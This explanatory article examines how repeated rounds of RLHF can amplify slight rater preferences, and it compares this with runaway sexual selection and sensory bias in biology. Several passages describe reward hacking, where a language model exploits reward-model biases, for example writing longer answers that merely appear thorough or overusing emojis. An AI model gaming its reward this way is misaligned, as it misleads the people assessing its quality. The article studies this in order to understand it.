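# When repeated reinforcement learning turns a weak reward model preference into a runaway one

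## How a reward model and a language model are trained in turns

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. Developers use it where no program can check whether an answer is right, such as when deciding which of two poems is better or which explanation is clearer. They show a judge two responses to the same prompt and record which one the judge prefers. They use many such choices to train a second model, the reward model, to score responses, and then adjust the language model so that its responses score higher. Large developers usually repeat the process by collecting new choices on the improved model's responses, retraining the reward model and adjusting the language model again.

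Judges have slight preferences that have little to do with quality. They may favour longer answers, answers that agree with them, or vivid words. The reward model learns such a preference from the judges, and the language model learns it from the reward model. The judges then assess the language model's new responses. Over repeated rounds, the preference might stay harmless or grow until it dominates what the language model writes.

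### The loop, step by step

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, write the procedure out as an algorithm. In outline:

1. Developers start from a language model that they have already fine-tuned on example answers. The usual name for the model in training is the policy: a probability distribution over the possible responses to a prompt.
2. For each prompt they sample two responses from the current policy.
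3. A judge picks the better one. The judge may be a human rater or another AI model. In simulated experiments like that of Wolf and colleagues, a larger reward model stands in for people.
4. They fit the reward model to these choices.
5. They optimise the policy against the reward model, commonly with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), an algorithm that raises the probability of high-scoring responses in small steps.
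6. They go back to step 2 with the new policy. One pass is a round.

### A weak preference in numbers

Step 4 rests on a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for turning paired comparisons into scores. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two responses to the same prompt, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A))).

Training adjusts the reward model until these probabilities fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. Only the differences between scores affect the probabilities, so adding five points to every response's score leaves them unchanged.

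When two responses are equally good but only one has some feature, such as a pet word, the extra score that the feature earns is its reward edge, δ. The response with the feature wins 52.5% of comparisons when δ = 0.1, 62% when δ = 0.5, and 88% when δ = 2. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) converts such scores to the Elo scale used in chess, on which an edge of 0.1 is about 17 points.

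In *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's researchers describe asking their raters to grade each preference by strength. On helpfulness comparisons, their reward model picked the raters' choice 80.7% of the time when the raters had marked it "significantly better", and 54.7% when they had marked it "negligibly better" or were unsure. Those figures measure accuracy rather than the size of the reward model's preference, but a 52.5% preference is clearly faint. The extra 0.1 matters most when the two responses are otherwise nearly equal. If the response with the feature is already two points better on other grounds, an extra 0.1 raises its chance of winning by only one percentage point.

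Nobody reading the comparisons would notice a tilt of this size. On a test set of 1,000 pairs, the number the Llama 2 team held out from each batch, the standard error is 1.6 points, so a 2.5-point tilt could easily be chance. But the same team collected over 1.4 million comparisons. If a tenth of those pairs differed in the feature, the tilt would be almost twenty standard errors from zero. A reward model can therefore learn a preference too weak for its developers to see. Lambert points out in *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF that the single score has to compress helpfulness, honesty, tone, format, length and taste, along with the rater's own psychology, and that over-optimisation amplifies these data biases.

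### The KL penalty and its anchor

If developers optimised for the score alone, step 5 would drive the policy towards whatever text scores highest, sensible or not. They therefore charge the policy for moving away from a reference policy, the anchor. For a response y to a prompt x, the quantity to maximise becomes

r(x, y) − λ · log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)],

where π is the policy, π_ref the anchor and λ the price of moving. Averaged over the policy's own responses, the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. The inverse of the price, β = 1/λ, is the optimisation strength. (Many papers use the letter β for the price itself.)

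The penalty is often very small. Bai and colleagues set λ to 0.001 and thought the penalty might be unnecessary. The divergence typically stayed below 100, so the penalty stayed below 0.1, no more than the slight advantage in the example above. Meta used 0.01 for its smaller Llama 2 models and 0.005 for the larger ones, on rescaled rewards. It found that the penalty helped keep training stable and reduced reward hacking, in which the reward model gives high scores to responses that people rate poorly.

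### Why developers retrain the reward model

A reward model is trained only on the text in its comparisons. Optimisation then moves the policy towards responses that were rare or absent in that text, so the reward model has to score them by extrapolation. Bai and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, tested how unreliable these scores become. They split their comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, optimised a policy against one and scored it with the other. The two models' scores agreed up to about 150,000 training samples. After that, the reward model used for optimisation scored the policy higher than the other did.

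They attributed the problem to a shortage of data at the high end of the scale, and their remedy set the pattern for later work. Roughly every week for about five weeks, they deployed their best policies to crowdworkers, collected comparisons of the responses, mixed these with the older data, and trained a new reward model and a new policy. To check that the gain did not come simply from having more data, they ran a controlled experiment with about 44,000 comparisons on each side. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy whose data came partly from the later rounds. Judging responses also got harder as they improved, and the final reward model was right on 74% of the earliest test comparisons but 67% of the latest.

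Meta's team collected comparisons for Llama 2 in weekly batches and trained five successive versions. They did this for the same reason, that reward model accuracy "can quickly degrade" without samples from the newest policy. Up to the third version, they fine-tuned the policy only on the best responses from the version just before it, and the third version was worse at rhyming than its predecessors. After that, they included the best responses from all earlier versions. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta ran six rounds for Llama 3 and trained each reward model on all the preference data it had by then.

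The best public measurement of how fast a reward model loses accuracy on new data is in *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), which describes fifteen successive versions of a social chat model for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The reward model of September 2024 was right on 72.5% of comparisons from its own batch, but on only 56% to 58% of comparisons from the next three batches, where chance is 50%. By December, after three rounds of retraining, accuracy on the newest batch had recovered to 74.2%. Changes in the language model may not explain the whole drop, because the users, their prompts and the product were also changing.

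Retraining gives the judge a chance to correct the reward model. Once the policy has begun to overuse a word, many responses in the new comparisons contain it, and a judge who finds them tiresome can reject them. This works only as long as the judge's own taste doesn't change. If the judge has come to like the word more, the retrained reward model learns that stronger preference.

### Multi-round training in 2025 and 2026

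In production, the pipeline "is rarely a single pass", according to the introductory book *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026); developers keep updating the preference data and the reward models. A reward model trained on user traffic preferred Nie and colleagues' twelfth version to its predecessor 70.7% of the time, yet a measure of users' depth of engagement fell by 2.9%. The team now aims for a win rate of about 60% per version and stays below 65%. By the Bradley–Terry formula, a 60% win rate corresponds to a score gain of roughly 0.4, so a feature that adds 0.1 to the score could account for a quarter of a round's gain if it went from appearing in no responses to appearing in all of them.

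Some recent methods tie the reward much more closely to the policy. In *EvoRS* (2026), an automated designer reviews the policy's latest outputs at regular intervals during training and decides whether to revise the reward system. In *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026), the reward comes from a rubric, a written list of criteria, and training switches from the policy to the rubric when rewards stay saturated. Training the rubric at that point might well remove a criterion that every response already meets, which would work against a runaway preference.

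Other developers keep the reward fixed. *Rufus-Air* (2026) optimises against an open, ready-made reward model and subtracts a penalty for length. The language model can still exploit any bias in that reward model, but the bias cannot grow because the reward model does not change. The reinforcement learning in the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) used no learned reward model because a program could check every answer, so a growing preference is hardly a concern there.

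Methods also differ in their choice of anchor. In *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024), each of three rounds restarts from the initial policy. Nie and colleagues instead use a moving average of the initial and later policies, and *TPMM-DPO* (2026) uses a blend of the current and past policies as the next round's anchor. In *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue on theoretical grounds for moving the anchor. With a fixed anchor, the policy can come close to the best possible reward only if the penalty for moving away from it is weak. If developers reset the anchor to the latest policy, they can keep the penalty strong and the policy can still move far from its starting point over many rounds. Huang and colleagues find such resets in DeepSeek's methods and, implicitly, in those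 behind the Kimi models.

That work is about finding good answers, but the same arithmetic applies to bad habits. With a fixed anchor, the penalty in the tenth round covers all the distance the model has moved since the start. If the anchor moves after each round, the penalty covers only the distance since the ninth, so a preference that never changes can push the feature further every time. Growth in the feature from round to round therefore doesn't prove that any preference has grown stronger.

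### Amplification, saturation and runaway

Amplification is any rise in a feature's frequency or size that optimisation causes. The rise can be small and stop early, as when the KL penalty offsets the feature's reward advantage and the feature settles slightly above its starting level. Nie and colleagues saw a larger rise in the share of responses with emojis, which increased sharply around their eleventh and twelfth versions. The share fell after they changed the raters' guidelines and the data mix, but it ended at more than three times its original level.

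Amplification does not require a reward advantage. In a separate experiment, the same team removed all emojis from the text before the reward model scored it, so using emojis could not directly increase the reward. The average number of emojis per response still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. The team attributes this rise to the policy copying the style of earlier turns in the conversations.

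Saturation is the point where a feature stops growing because it has reached a limit. The limit may be physical, such as the maximum output length, or statistical, when almost every response already has the feature and so responses barely differ in it.

In a runaway, an increase in a feature strengthens the reward model's preference for it, which produces a larger increase. A state with little of the feature is therefore unstable, because a small increase is enough to start this cycle. Both runaway growth and other growth can end in saturation, so finding a feature at its ceiling doesn't show which kind occurred.

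The log-odds of a word, log[p / (1 − p)] for a frequency p, can grow without bound, even though the word cannot appear in more than 100% of responses. They are −4.6 at 1%, zero at 50%, 4.6 at 99% and 9.2 at 99.99%. On this scale, the step from 99% to 99.99% is as large as the step from 1% to 50%, though a reader would never notice it. The output limit caps the length of a response, so "unbounded" growth in length can only mean that nothing else stops it sooner.

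To find out whether a preference is growing, an experimenter can use response pairs that differ only in the feature and show the same pairs to the judge and the newly trained reward model after every round. If the response with the feature keeps winning 52.5% of the time while the policy uses the feature more and more, the preference is fixed and the policy is exploiting it. If the win rate also climbs, to 55% and then 60%, the preference is growing. To show that the feature's spread is the cause, the experimenter also needs to hold the feature's frequency down in a second run and find that the preference stays the same.

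The judge's and the reward model's preferences need to be measured separately because they can differ. When 1% of responses contain a word, only about 2% of random pairs differ in whether they contain it. A batch of 10,000 comparisons then has about 200 informative pairs, too few to detect a 2.5-point preference. When 50% of responses contain the word, the batch has about 5,000, which is enough. A reward model can therefore fail to learn the judge's preference in the first round and learn it in the third, even though the judge hasn't changed.

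That kind of growth should level off near the judge's own preference, so growth well past that point would need another cause. The judge's standards may have changed. Bai and colleagues suspected that their crowdworkers' expectations had changed after weeks of talking to better models. Or the reward model may acquire the policy's habits directly, which can happen when developers build it from a chat model, as Meta did for Llama 2.

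## Runaway selection: the mathematical model from mate choice

Evolutionary biologists have a mathematical theory of a preference that strengthens as the preferred feature spreads. They developed it to explain ornaments such as the peacock's tail, which attract mates but make survival harder. Charles Darwin proposed that such ornaments evolve because females choose the males that have them, but he could not explain why females preferred them. The statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher offered an explanation, first in 1915 and more fully in 1930. Grether and Hopkins (2024) write in *Sexual Selection and Speciation* that another fifty years passed before biologists formally modelled and tested such ideas.

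### Fisher's argument

Suppose males with slightly longer tails fly a little better. A female who prefers them tends to have sons who fly better, so genes for her preference spread along with genes for long tails. Once many females share the preference, a long tail also helps a male attract mates. Females who choose long-tailed males then have attractive sons, and the preference spreads further. Tails can keep lengthening even when they hinder flight, as long as the gain in matings outweighs the loss in survival.

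Fisher concluded that the ornament and the preference would advance together, at a speed proportional to the development already reached. This is exponential growth, and he called it a runaway process. He expected it to stop either when the ornament caused enough deaths to cancel its mating advantage, or when so many males died before the breeding season that nearly all the survivors found mates and gained little from being preferred.

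Theorists could not confirm that this was possible until 1981, when Russell Lande published a model in which many genes affect each trait. *Quantitative genetic models of sexual selection* (Mead and Arnold, 2004) points out that simpler models, with one gene for the ornament and one for the preference, cannot produce a runaway trait.

### Lande's two equations

Lande's model follows the males' mean ornament, z̄, and the females' mean preference, ȳ, from one generation to the next. Both sexes carry the genes for both traits, but only males grow the ornament and only females exercise the preference. Males contribute only genes, and every female mates and raises the same number of young whichever male she chooses, so selection never acts on the preference directly. Apart from chance, the preference changes only because the genes for it tend to occur together with genes for the ornament.

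Two quantities describe the inheritance. The genetic variance, G, measures how much males differ in their ornaments because of their genes. The genetic covariance, B, measures how strongly genes for a larger ornament and genes for a stronger preference tend to occur in the same individuals. The changes per generation are

Δz̄ = ½Gβ

Δȳ = ½Bβ.

In this section, β is the selection gradient, not optimisation strength. It measures the net force of selection on the ornament and is positive when males with larger ornaments gain more through mating than they lose through early death. The factor of ½ appears because selection acts on the ornament only in fathers, who supply half of the genes. The second equation has no term for selection on the preference itself. It uses the same β as the first, so the preference changes only when the ornament does.

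Choosy mating creates the covariance, even if the two sets of genes are on different chromosomes. Females with strong preferences mate with long-tailed males. Their young inherit genes for a strong preference from the mother and genes for a long tail from the father, so the two kinds of gene accumulate in the same families. Sons carry the preference genes too, but the genes have no effect in them. As Day (2000) explains in *Sexual selection and the evolution of costly female preferences*, when females of the next generation choose long-tailed males, they also unintentionally choose males with these preference genes.

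Mead and Arnold describe how a biologist could measure the link. The biologist would let a series of males breed, then plot the average preference of each male's daughters against the average ornament of his sons. The slope of the best-fitting line is B/G, which is how much the preference rises for each unit increase in the ornament.

### A line of balance, and when it is unstable

Lande needed a formula for β to find out where evolution stops. In his model, a male's chance of survival follows a bell curve that peaks at ornament size θ and has width ω. A narrower curve means stronger natural selection, which pulls the average ornament size, z̄, back towards θ with a strength of (z̄ − θ)/ω².

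The females' pull in the other direction depends on the form of their preference. With an open-ended preference, a female's chance of mating with a given male is proportional to exp(yz), where z is the size of his ornament and y is the strength of her preference, so a larger ornament is always more attractive. If y = 0.1 and two males differ by one unit, she picks the larger ornament 52.5% of the time. This is the same figure as for a reward edge of 0.1, because the formula for a choice between two males is the Bradley–Terry formula. The females' average pull is simply ȳ, which gives

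β = ȳ − (z̄ − θ)/ω².

Evolution stops when β is zero, which happens when ȳ = (z̄ − θ)/ω². These resting points form a line, because for every ornament size some strength of preference exactly cancels natural selection. The slope of the line, s = 1/ω², is the extra preference needed to hold the ornament one unit further from its best size for survival. *Evolution of Mating Preference and Sexual Dimorphism* (Lande and Arnold, 1985) adds that chance can move populations to different points on the line, which would help explain why closely related species often differ most in the ornaments of their males.

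Now suppose that chance lifts the average preference above the line by a small gap, D. The selection gradient β is then equal to D. Over one generation the ornament grows by ½GD and the preference by ½BD. The larger ornament needs s × ½GD more preference to hold it, so the new gap is

D + ½BD − s × ½GD = D × [1 + ½G(B/G − s)].

If B/G is smaller than s, the gap shrinks and the population returns to the line. If B/G is larger than s, each unit of ornament brings more preference than is needed to maintain it, and the gap grows by the same percentage every generation. This is the exponential runaway that Fisher predicted. Strong natural selection makes the line steeper and a runaway less likely.

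Lande and Arnold tested whether the runaway would still occur if females also had a version of the ornament. Genes for long tails usually lengthen the tails of both sexes, and long tails may harm females too. In their model, as long as only choosy mating links the preference to the other traits, selection on female tails slows a runaway but does not change the condition for it.

### Two populations in numbers

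In this example, an ornament is measured in standard deviations from its best size, with ω² = 20 and therefore s = 0.05. A male two standard deviations above the best size survives about 90% as often as a male at the best size. Two populations both have G = 0.5. Both start with the ornament at its best size and an average preference of zero, and then chance raises the average preference to 0.1.

The two populations differ only in the genetic variance of female preference. An approximation that Mark Kirkpatrick and Nick Barton published in 1997 implies that B/G is about half this variance when preferences are open-ended. If the variance is 0.06 in one population and 0.2 in the other, B/G is about 0.03 in the first, below the threshold of 0.05, and about 0.1 in the second, above it.

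| Generation | Stable case: ornament | Stable case: preference | Runaway case: ornament | Runaway case: preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 50 | 1.1 | 0.13 | 1.7 | 0.27 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 0.16 | 4.9 | 0.59 |
| 200 | 3.2 | 0.19 | 22 | 2.3 |
| Final | 5.0 | 0.25 | no limit | no limit |

The gap shrinks by 0.5% per generation in the stable case and grows by 1.25% in the runaway case, where it doubles about every 56 generations. If chance had lowered the preference to −0.1 instead, the second population would have run away towards ever smaller ornaments.

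The stable population still ends up with an extreme ornament, five standard deviations above the best size, where a male survives only a little more than half as often as a male at the best size. With no covariance, the preference would have stayed at 0.1 and the ornament would have stopped at two standard deviations. This is the fixed preference that the theory of sensory bias describes. For populations that start at the best size, the final ornament is the initial gap divided by (s − B/G). Feedback too weak for a runaway can therefore still multiply the effect of a slight preference, here by 2.5, and the multiplier grows without limit as B/G approaches s.

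At generation 100, the average ornament in the runaway population is almost exactly as large as the stable population's final average, but the runaway population's preference is more than twice as strong and is still growing at an increasing rate.

The runaway figures for generation 200 are impossible in practice, because only a few males in a million would survive with such an ornament. Lande and Arnold accept that a runaway could drive a population extinct. The runaway could also stop earlier, if survival falls faster at extreme sizes than the bell curve implies, or if females with extreme preferences fail to find a suitable mate.

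### Open-ended, relative and absolute preferences

Lande also modelled two kinds of preference in which females have a favourite size. A female with an absolute preference likes one particular size best regardless of the males around her, while a female with a relative preference likes a male who exceeds the current average by a certain amount. In both cases, ν measures her tolerance for males who differ from her favourite size. The line of balance has a slope of ν²/ω² for relative preferences and 1 + ν²/ω² for absolute ones.

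The additional 1 makes a large difference. Females with an open-ended preference always favour longer tails, but females that like 12-centimetre tails best stop favouring longer ones once tails reach 12 centimetres. A runaway then requires their average favourite length to rise by more than a centimetre for every centimetre that tails grow, even if long tails do no harm.

Hall, Kirkpatrick and West (2000), in *Runaway Sexual Selection When Female Preferences Are Directly Selected*, compared the three kinds of preference and found open-ended ones particularly prone to a runaway. Absolute preferences needed very large differences between females to run away. Under the approximation used above, the genetic variance in the females' favourite size would have to exceed 2ν², and the model already assumes that ν² is much greater than the variance in the males' ornaments.

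Lande's equations assume that G and B stay constant, that the population is infinite and that a female can survey every male in it. Roff and Fairbairn (2014), in *The evolution of phenotypes and genetic parameters under preferential mating*, dropped these assumptions in a simulation. They gave 10,000 animals 100 genes for each trait, let the genetic variances and covariance evolve, and allowed each female to inspect at most 5, 20 or 100 males. In the 20 real species for which they found data, females inspected 4.5 males on average. Roff and Fairbairn ran the simulations for up to 10,000 generations. From the hundredth generation onwards, they put each generation's genetic values into Lande's condition and compared its predictions with the outcome.

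For absolute preferences, the condition predicted no runaways and none occurred. For relative preferences without natural selection on the ornament, it predicted a runaway every time, and the ornament moved by an average of 167 standard deviations. The second case was an easy test, because without natural selection s is zero and any positive covariance is enough to meet the condition.

The predictions failed when relative preferences and natural selection acted together. When females could inspect only five males, the condition predicted runaways for the choosiest females, but none occurred. When they could inspect 20 or 100, it predicted a runaway for about 15% of the parameter combinations, but Roff and Fairbairn observed one in every combination. They stopped these runs when fewer than 1% of males survived.

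The extra cases may not have been runaways in Fisher's sense. The ornament moved by 6.6 standard deviations on average, while the preference, measured as the margin by which a female's favourite exceeds the average male, moved by only 0.5. Roff and Fairbairn acknowledge that an infinite population might eventually have reached a balance. Some of these populations may therefore have been heading for a stable but lethal ornament while the preference barely strengthened.

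The simulations also suggest that runaway selection may be slow. The genetic correlation between ornament and preference, which is B rescaled to lie between −1 and 1, was below 0.2 for most settings and close to zero for relative preferences. When the correlation is this weak, the preference follows the ornament very slowly, even if the balance is unstable. Roff and Fairbairn conclude that rapid joint evolution is unlikely in nature. They think conditions for it are best in species whose males gather to display, where females can compare many of them.

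### Costs of choosing

In Lande's model, a female loses nothing by being choosy. In nature, she may lose time or energy, or expose herself to predators, while she compares males. Even a tiny loss can change the result. On the line of balance, the forces on the ornament cancel and no force holds the preference in place. If choosy females leave slightly fewer young, the preference weakens a little each generation, the ornament shrinks with it, and the population slides down the line. Day reports that in simple models any such loss, however small, prevents exaggeration. In Day's own model, preferences evolve easily despite the loss once the best ornament size for survival varies across the species' range.

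Other models also allow exaggeration. Hall and colleagues found that selection against the preference makes a runaway less likely but still possible, provided that the females with the strongest preferences mate with the most ornamented males often enough. This fits Day's point that a small cost slowly erodes a preference on a stable line, but if the line is unstable, feedback can carry the population away faster than the cost pulls it back. Mead and Arnold describe models in which costs cause ornaments to grow and shrink in endless cycles.

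Mead and Arnold's review covers 20 models that followed Lande's, and both stable and runaway outcomes are possible in every type of model. They suggest that stable outcomes may be the most common in nature because these need less extreme genetic values, a judgement based on which values are plausible rather than on a count of species. They knew of no data on how strongly selection acts directly on preferences, or on whether the genetic variances and covariances of ornaments and preferences stay constant over time.

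### Preferences that shift with the males females meet

Elaborate ornaments are common, but biologists have often found little or no genetic covariance between ornament and preference, for example in junglefowl, collared flycatchers and one species of fruit fly. Bailey and Moore (2012), in *Runaway Sexual Selection Without Genetic Correlations*, show that a runaway can do without it. In many species a female's preference depends partly on the males she has encountered. They therefore model it as an inherited part plus ψ times the ornament of the males she meets. The feedback coefficient, ψ, is the amount by which her preference shifts when their average ornament changes by one unit. The second of Lande's equations becomes

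Δȳ = ½(B + ψG)β,

and the condition for a runaway becomes B/G + ψ > s.

If B is zero, a ψ greater than s is enough to cause runaway. In the numerical example, a ψ of 0.1 with no covariance would reproduce the runaway columns exactly, because each additional unit of ornament would increase the females' pull by 0.1 and the opposing pull of natural selection by only 0.05. The females would not need to differ genetically in their preferences. The line of balance stays where it was, because evolution still stops only when β is zero. The theory of repeated training rounds uses the same coefficient, with a judge or reward model in place of the females.

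Bailey and Moore's main example is the field cricket *Teleogryllus oceanicus*. In some populations, a mutation leaves males with wings that cannot produce song, so the amount of song a young female hears depends on the genes of the males around her. Females become choosier after hearing more attractive songs, which makes ψ positive. Estimates of ψ range from about −0.6 to 0.4 across populations. We can't conclude from these estimates alone that any population is undergoing runaway selection, because the threshold for runaway selection also depends on how strongly natural selection acts on the song. At the time, Bailey and Moore knew of only three studies that had estimated ψ for sexual selection in any species.

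When ψ is negative, meeting highly ornamented males weakens a female's preference. A runaway then needs a larger genetic covariance, and if ψ is negative enough the population stays stable.

A positive ψ can also start the process before any covariance exists. If a slightly larger ornament helps males survive and females do not yet choose mates by it, natural selection makes the ornament more common. Females then meet it more often, and their preference for it rises. Fisher's 1915 paper suggested that mate choice began with features that "readily attract attention". When Bailey and Moore extended their model so that choosing mates lowers a female's fitness, the preference and the ornament moved in cycles, and a positive ψ made the swings larger.

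Runaway selection can also occur without mate choice. *Runaway evolution from male‐male competition* (Moore, McGlothlin and Wolf, 2021) models males who fight over mates and judge their rivals by a signal, such as horn size. A male becomes more aggressive when his own signal is larger than his opponent's. An aggressive opponent is more dangerous if he has a large body, so intimidating rivals becomes more valuable as bodies grow. If males with larger signals tend, for genetic reasons, to have larger bodies, selection for large signals increases body size, which strengthens the selection for large signals. Without this genetic link, the signal stops growing at a fixed size.

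## Sensory bias: a fixed preference that the trait evolves to exploit

In the sensory bias theory, the ornament evolves to exploit a fixed preference, whereas in Fisher's rival theory the preference grows because the ornament does. Females already respond strongly to some colour, sound or movement, either because natural selection tuned their senses for finding food and avoiding predators or because of how their nervous systems work. A male who happens to produce that stimulus gets more matings, so the ornament spreads. A judge who likes vivid words after a lifetime of reading is in the same position as these females if that liking doesn't change while developers train the language model.

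### Both theories in one equation

In 2005 the biologists Rebecca Fuller, David Houle and Joseph Travis put sensory bias into the same quantitative-genetic framework as runaway selection. In a condensed form that extends Lande's notation, the average preference changes in one generation by

Δȳ = ½Vη + ½Bβ + Cγ.

- ½Vη is selection on the choice itself. V is the genetic variance of the preference, and η is positive if choosy females raise more young and negative if choosing costs them young.
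- ½Bβ is Lande's term, the change that selection on the ornament causes through the covariance B.
- Cγ comes from outside mating. γ is selection on some other trait, such as attraction to orange food, and C is the genetic covariance between that trait and the preference. There is no ½ because both sexes have to eat.

Lande's model keeps only ½Bβ, setting η and γ to zero, while strict sensory bias keeps only Cγ, setting η and B to zero. In *The evolution of preference strength under sensory bias*, Frame and Servedio (2012) write that Fuller, Houle and Travis held that a sensory bias by definition evolves through natural selection on perception, not through sexual selection. Frame and Servedio answer that a definition can't remove B, because choosy mating creates it whenever the ornament and the preference both vary genetically. We therefore need to test whether B is small enough to ignore.

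Suppose that it is, and that selection on foraging has finished its work and left the preference at a value y₀. The ornament then grows until the gain in matings balances the loss in survival. In the earlier notation, with θ the best size for survival and 1/ω² the strength of natural selection, this happens at

z̄ = θ + ω²y₀.

In the earlier example, a fixed preference of 0.1 took the ornament to two standard deviations. Doubling the preference would take it to four, and so would halving the strength of natural selection.

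A population with a fixed preference of 0.1 is hard to tell apart from the runaway population of the previous section at the start. In both, the ornament grows by 0.025 standard deviations in the first generation. After ten generations, it has reached 0.24 under the fixed preference and 0.26 in the runaway population, but after 200 it has reached 1.8 and 22, respectively. Growth under a fixed preference slows from the beginning, while runaway growth speeds up.

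The limit on tail length depends on how much long tails reduce survival. If they did no harm, a fixed open-ended preference would lengthen tails by 0.025 standard deviations every generation for as long as genetic variation lasted. Developers remove a similar limit when they move a language model's anchor after every round.

### Swordtails

Males of some species of *Xiphophorus*, a genus of small freshwater fish, have a sword, a brightly coloured extension of the lower tail fin. The sword attracts females but makes the males easier for predators to see. Other species in the genus, the platyfish, have no sword. In laboratory tests published in 1990, Alexandra Basolo found that platyfish females preferred males with swords to the swordless males of their own species. At the time, biologists thought platyfish had branched off before the sword evolved, so the preference appeared to be older than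 the sword.

Family trees based on DNA undermined that inference. Kang, Schartl and colleagues (2013), in *Comprehensive phylogenetic analysis of all species of swordtails and platies*, built one from all 26 known species. Their maximum-likelihood analyses favoured a common ancestor with a sword, with proportional likelihoods between 0.92 and 0.996. They also used parsimony, which looks for the history with the fewest changes. The results depended on how they defined a sword, including whether an uncoloured extension counted, but never favoured a swordless ancestor. Platyfish may therefore descend from fish with swords. After the males lost their swords, the females could have kept a preference that had evolved together with the sword.

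Better evidence for an older preference comes from *Priapella*, a closely related genus. Its males have no swords, and neither do the males of any other genus in the family except the swordtails' own. Basolo found that *Priapella* females preferred males with swords. Unless the preference evolved twice, it existed before the sword did.

Ord (2026), in *Mechanistic constraint and evolutionary history matter for the origin of innovation*, concludes that later analyses still support this order. But Ord also argues that experiments indicate females prefer larger mates in general, rather than swords specifically. A sword makes a male look larger without the physiological difficulty of growing a bigger body. Male sailfin mollies, from the same family, have an enlarged back fin that produces the same illusion. Mollies have never had swords, yet when researchers showed females videos of male mollies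 with digitally added swords, the females preferred those males.

On this account, the females' preference did not need to change when the sword appeared, because the sword gave males an easier way to satisfy it. Similarly, if a judge treats length as a sign of thoroughness, a language model can satisfy the judge by writing longer answers instead of more thorough ones.

### Guppies and orange discs

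Female guppies in many streams prefer males with larger or brighter orange spots. *A possible non-sexual origin of mate preference* (Rodd, Hughes and colleagues, 2002) describes how guppies of both sexes in Trinidad rush to eat orange fruit that falls into the water. The researchers suspected that the females' preference for orange males was a side effect of their attraction to this fruit.

They first tested wild fish at eight sites. In each of 88 tests, they laid a small painted disc on a leaf at the bottom of a pool and recorded for five minutes which fish approached or pecked it. Adult females pecked orange discs 117 times and red ones 68 times, but black, green and yellow ones only 13 times combined. Of the males' 91 pecks, 88 were at orange or red discs, which a female preference for orange mates would not by itself explain.

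Rodd and colleagues then tested 149 laboratory-bred fish whose grandparents came from six populations, two in each of three river systems. They gave each fish a choice of discs in eight colours. They also measured mate preference in the same populations by letting females choose between males raised on three levels of carotenoids, the pigments that colour the orange spots. How often a population's females pecked the orange discs accounted for 94% of the variation between populations in how strongly females preferred colourful males. How often its males pecked them accounted for 74%.

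Those percentages come from six populations but only three independent comparisons. To control for differences between rivers, Rodd and colleagues measured each population against its own river's average. Each river had only two populations, so one was always as far above the average as the other was below it. A correlation this close is still striking, but it is far more likely to arise by chance with three comparisons than with six.

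At one field site, Tripp Trace, females were strongly attracted to orange discs even though earlier work had found that females there did not prefer orange males. Rodd and colleagues take this as evidence that the attraction to orange food came first, since it would be odd for a side effect of mate choice to remain after the mate preference was gone. It also means that attraction to orange objects is not enough to produce a preference for orange males.

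### Evidence that could separate the theories

Basolo and the biologist John Endler proposed four requirements for showing that an ornament evolved to exploit an existing bias. Females must choose mates by the ornament, the ornament must have been absent or rudimentary in their ancestors, those ancestors must have had the preference, and the senses or nervous system must have a bias in the same direction. Rodd and colleagues could show female choice and a matching bias, but nobody had yet mapped orange spots and the preference for them onto the guppies' family tree. The evidence from related species was mixed. Females of two molly species preferred males of their own species with an unusual orange spot, but a study of *Poecilia picta*, whose males have orange spots, found no sign that females chose by them.

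An ancestral preference is evidence about how the process began, but it doesn't rule out a later runaway, because Fisher's account also requires the ornament to have some initial advantage. Rodd and colleagues allow that all guppy populations may have started with a similar attraction to orange, and that a Fisher process may then have caused their mate preferences to diverge.

The other obvious test for Fisher's mechanism is whether preference and ornament vary together within a population, using the comparison of sons and daughters that Mead and Arnold describe. A correlation between populations is not enough, because sensory bias can produce a perfect one without any feedback. If a given ornament reduces survival equally everywhere, populations with stronger preferences end with proportionally larger ornaments. Even a correlation within a population shows only that B exists, not that it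 is large enough for a runaway.

Across guppy populations, the expected correlation between females' attraction to orange discs and the area of orange on males was absent (r = −0.05). A simple sensory bias could still be operating if the disadvantages of being orange differ between streams, but this result does not support it.

Fuller, Houle and Travis objected more generally that most studies offered as evidence for sensory bias explain the design of the signal, such as why males are orange and not blue, but not why females' preference is as strong as it is. The sword experiments, for example, suggest that males exploited a liking for large mates, but they don't show whether that liking has since grown stronger. The guppy study comes closer to explaining the strength of a preference, because it relates differences in the strength of mate preference to differences in foraging behaviour.

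### Whether a sensory bias can strengthen

Frame and Servedio asked whether a preference that began as a sensory bias would strengthen once males had evolved to exploit it. In their model, males are either blue or yellow, and one colour is more conspicuous. Predators kill conspicuous males more often, but a female who meets one male of each colour is α times more likely to mate with the conspicuous one. They then add a rare gene variant that multiplies α by a further factor. Choosing neither harms the female nor directly benefits her, so the variant can spread only by being inherited together with the conspicuous colour.

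In a single population, the variant's frequency rose by at most a quarter of a percentage point over 10,000 generations. The change per generation is proportional to the linkage disequilibrium, D, which measures how much more often than chance the variant occurs together with the gene for the conspicuous colour. D plays the role that B plays in Lande's model. It stays small when all females share a bias from the start, because one colour soon takes over and only mutation supplies males of the other colour. Suppose 0.1% of animals carry the variant and 99.9% carry the gene for the conspicuous colour. D is then at most one millionth, even if every animal with the variant also carries that gene. If only half the animals carried the gene, D could be 500 times as large.

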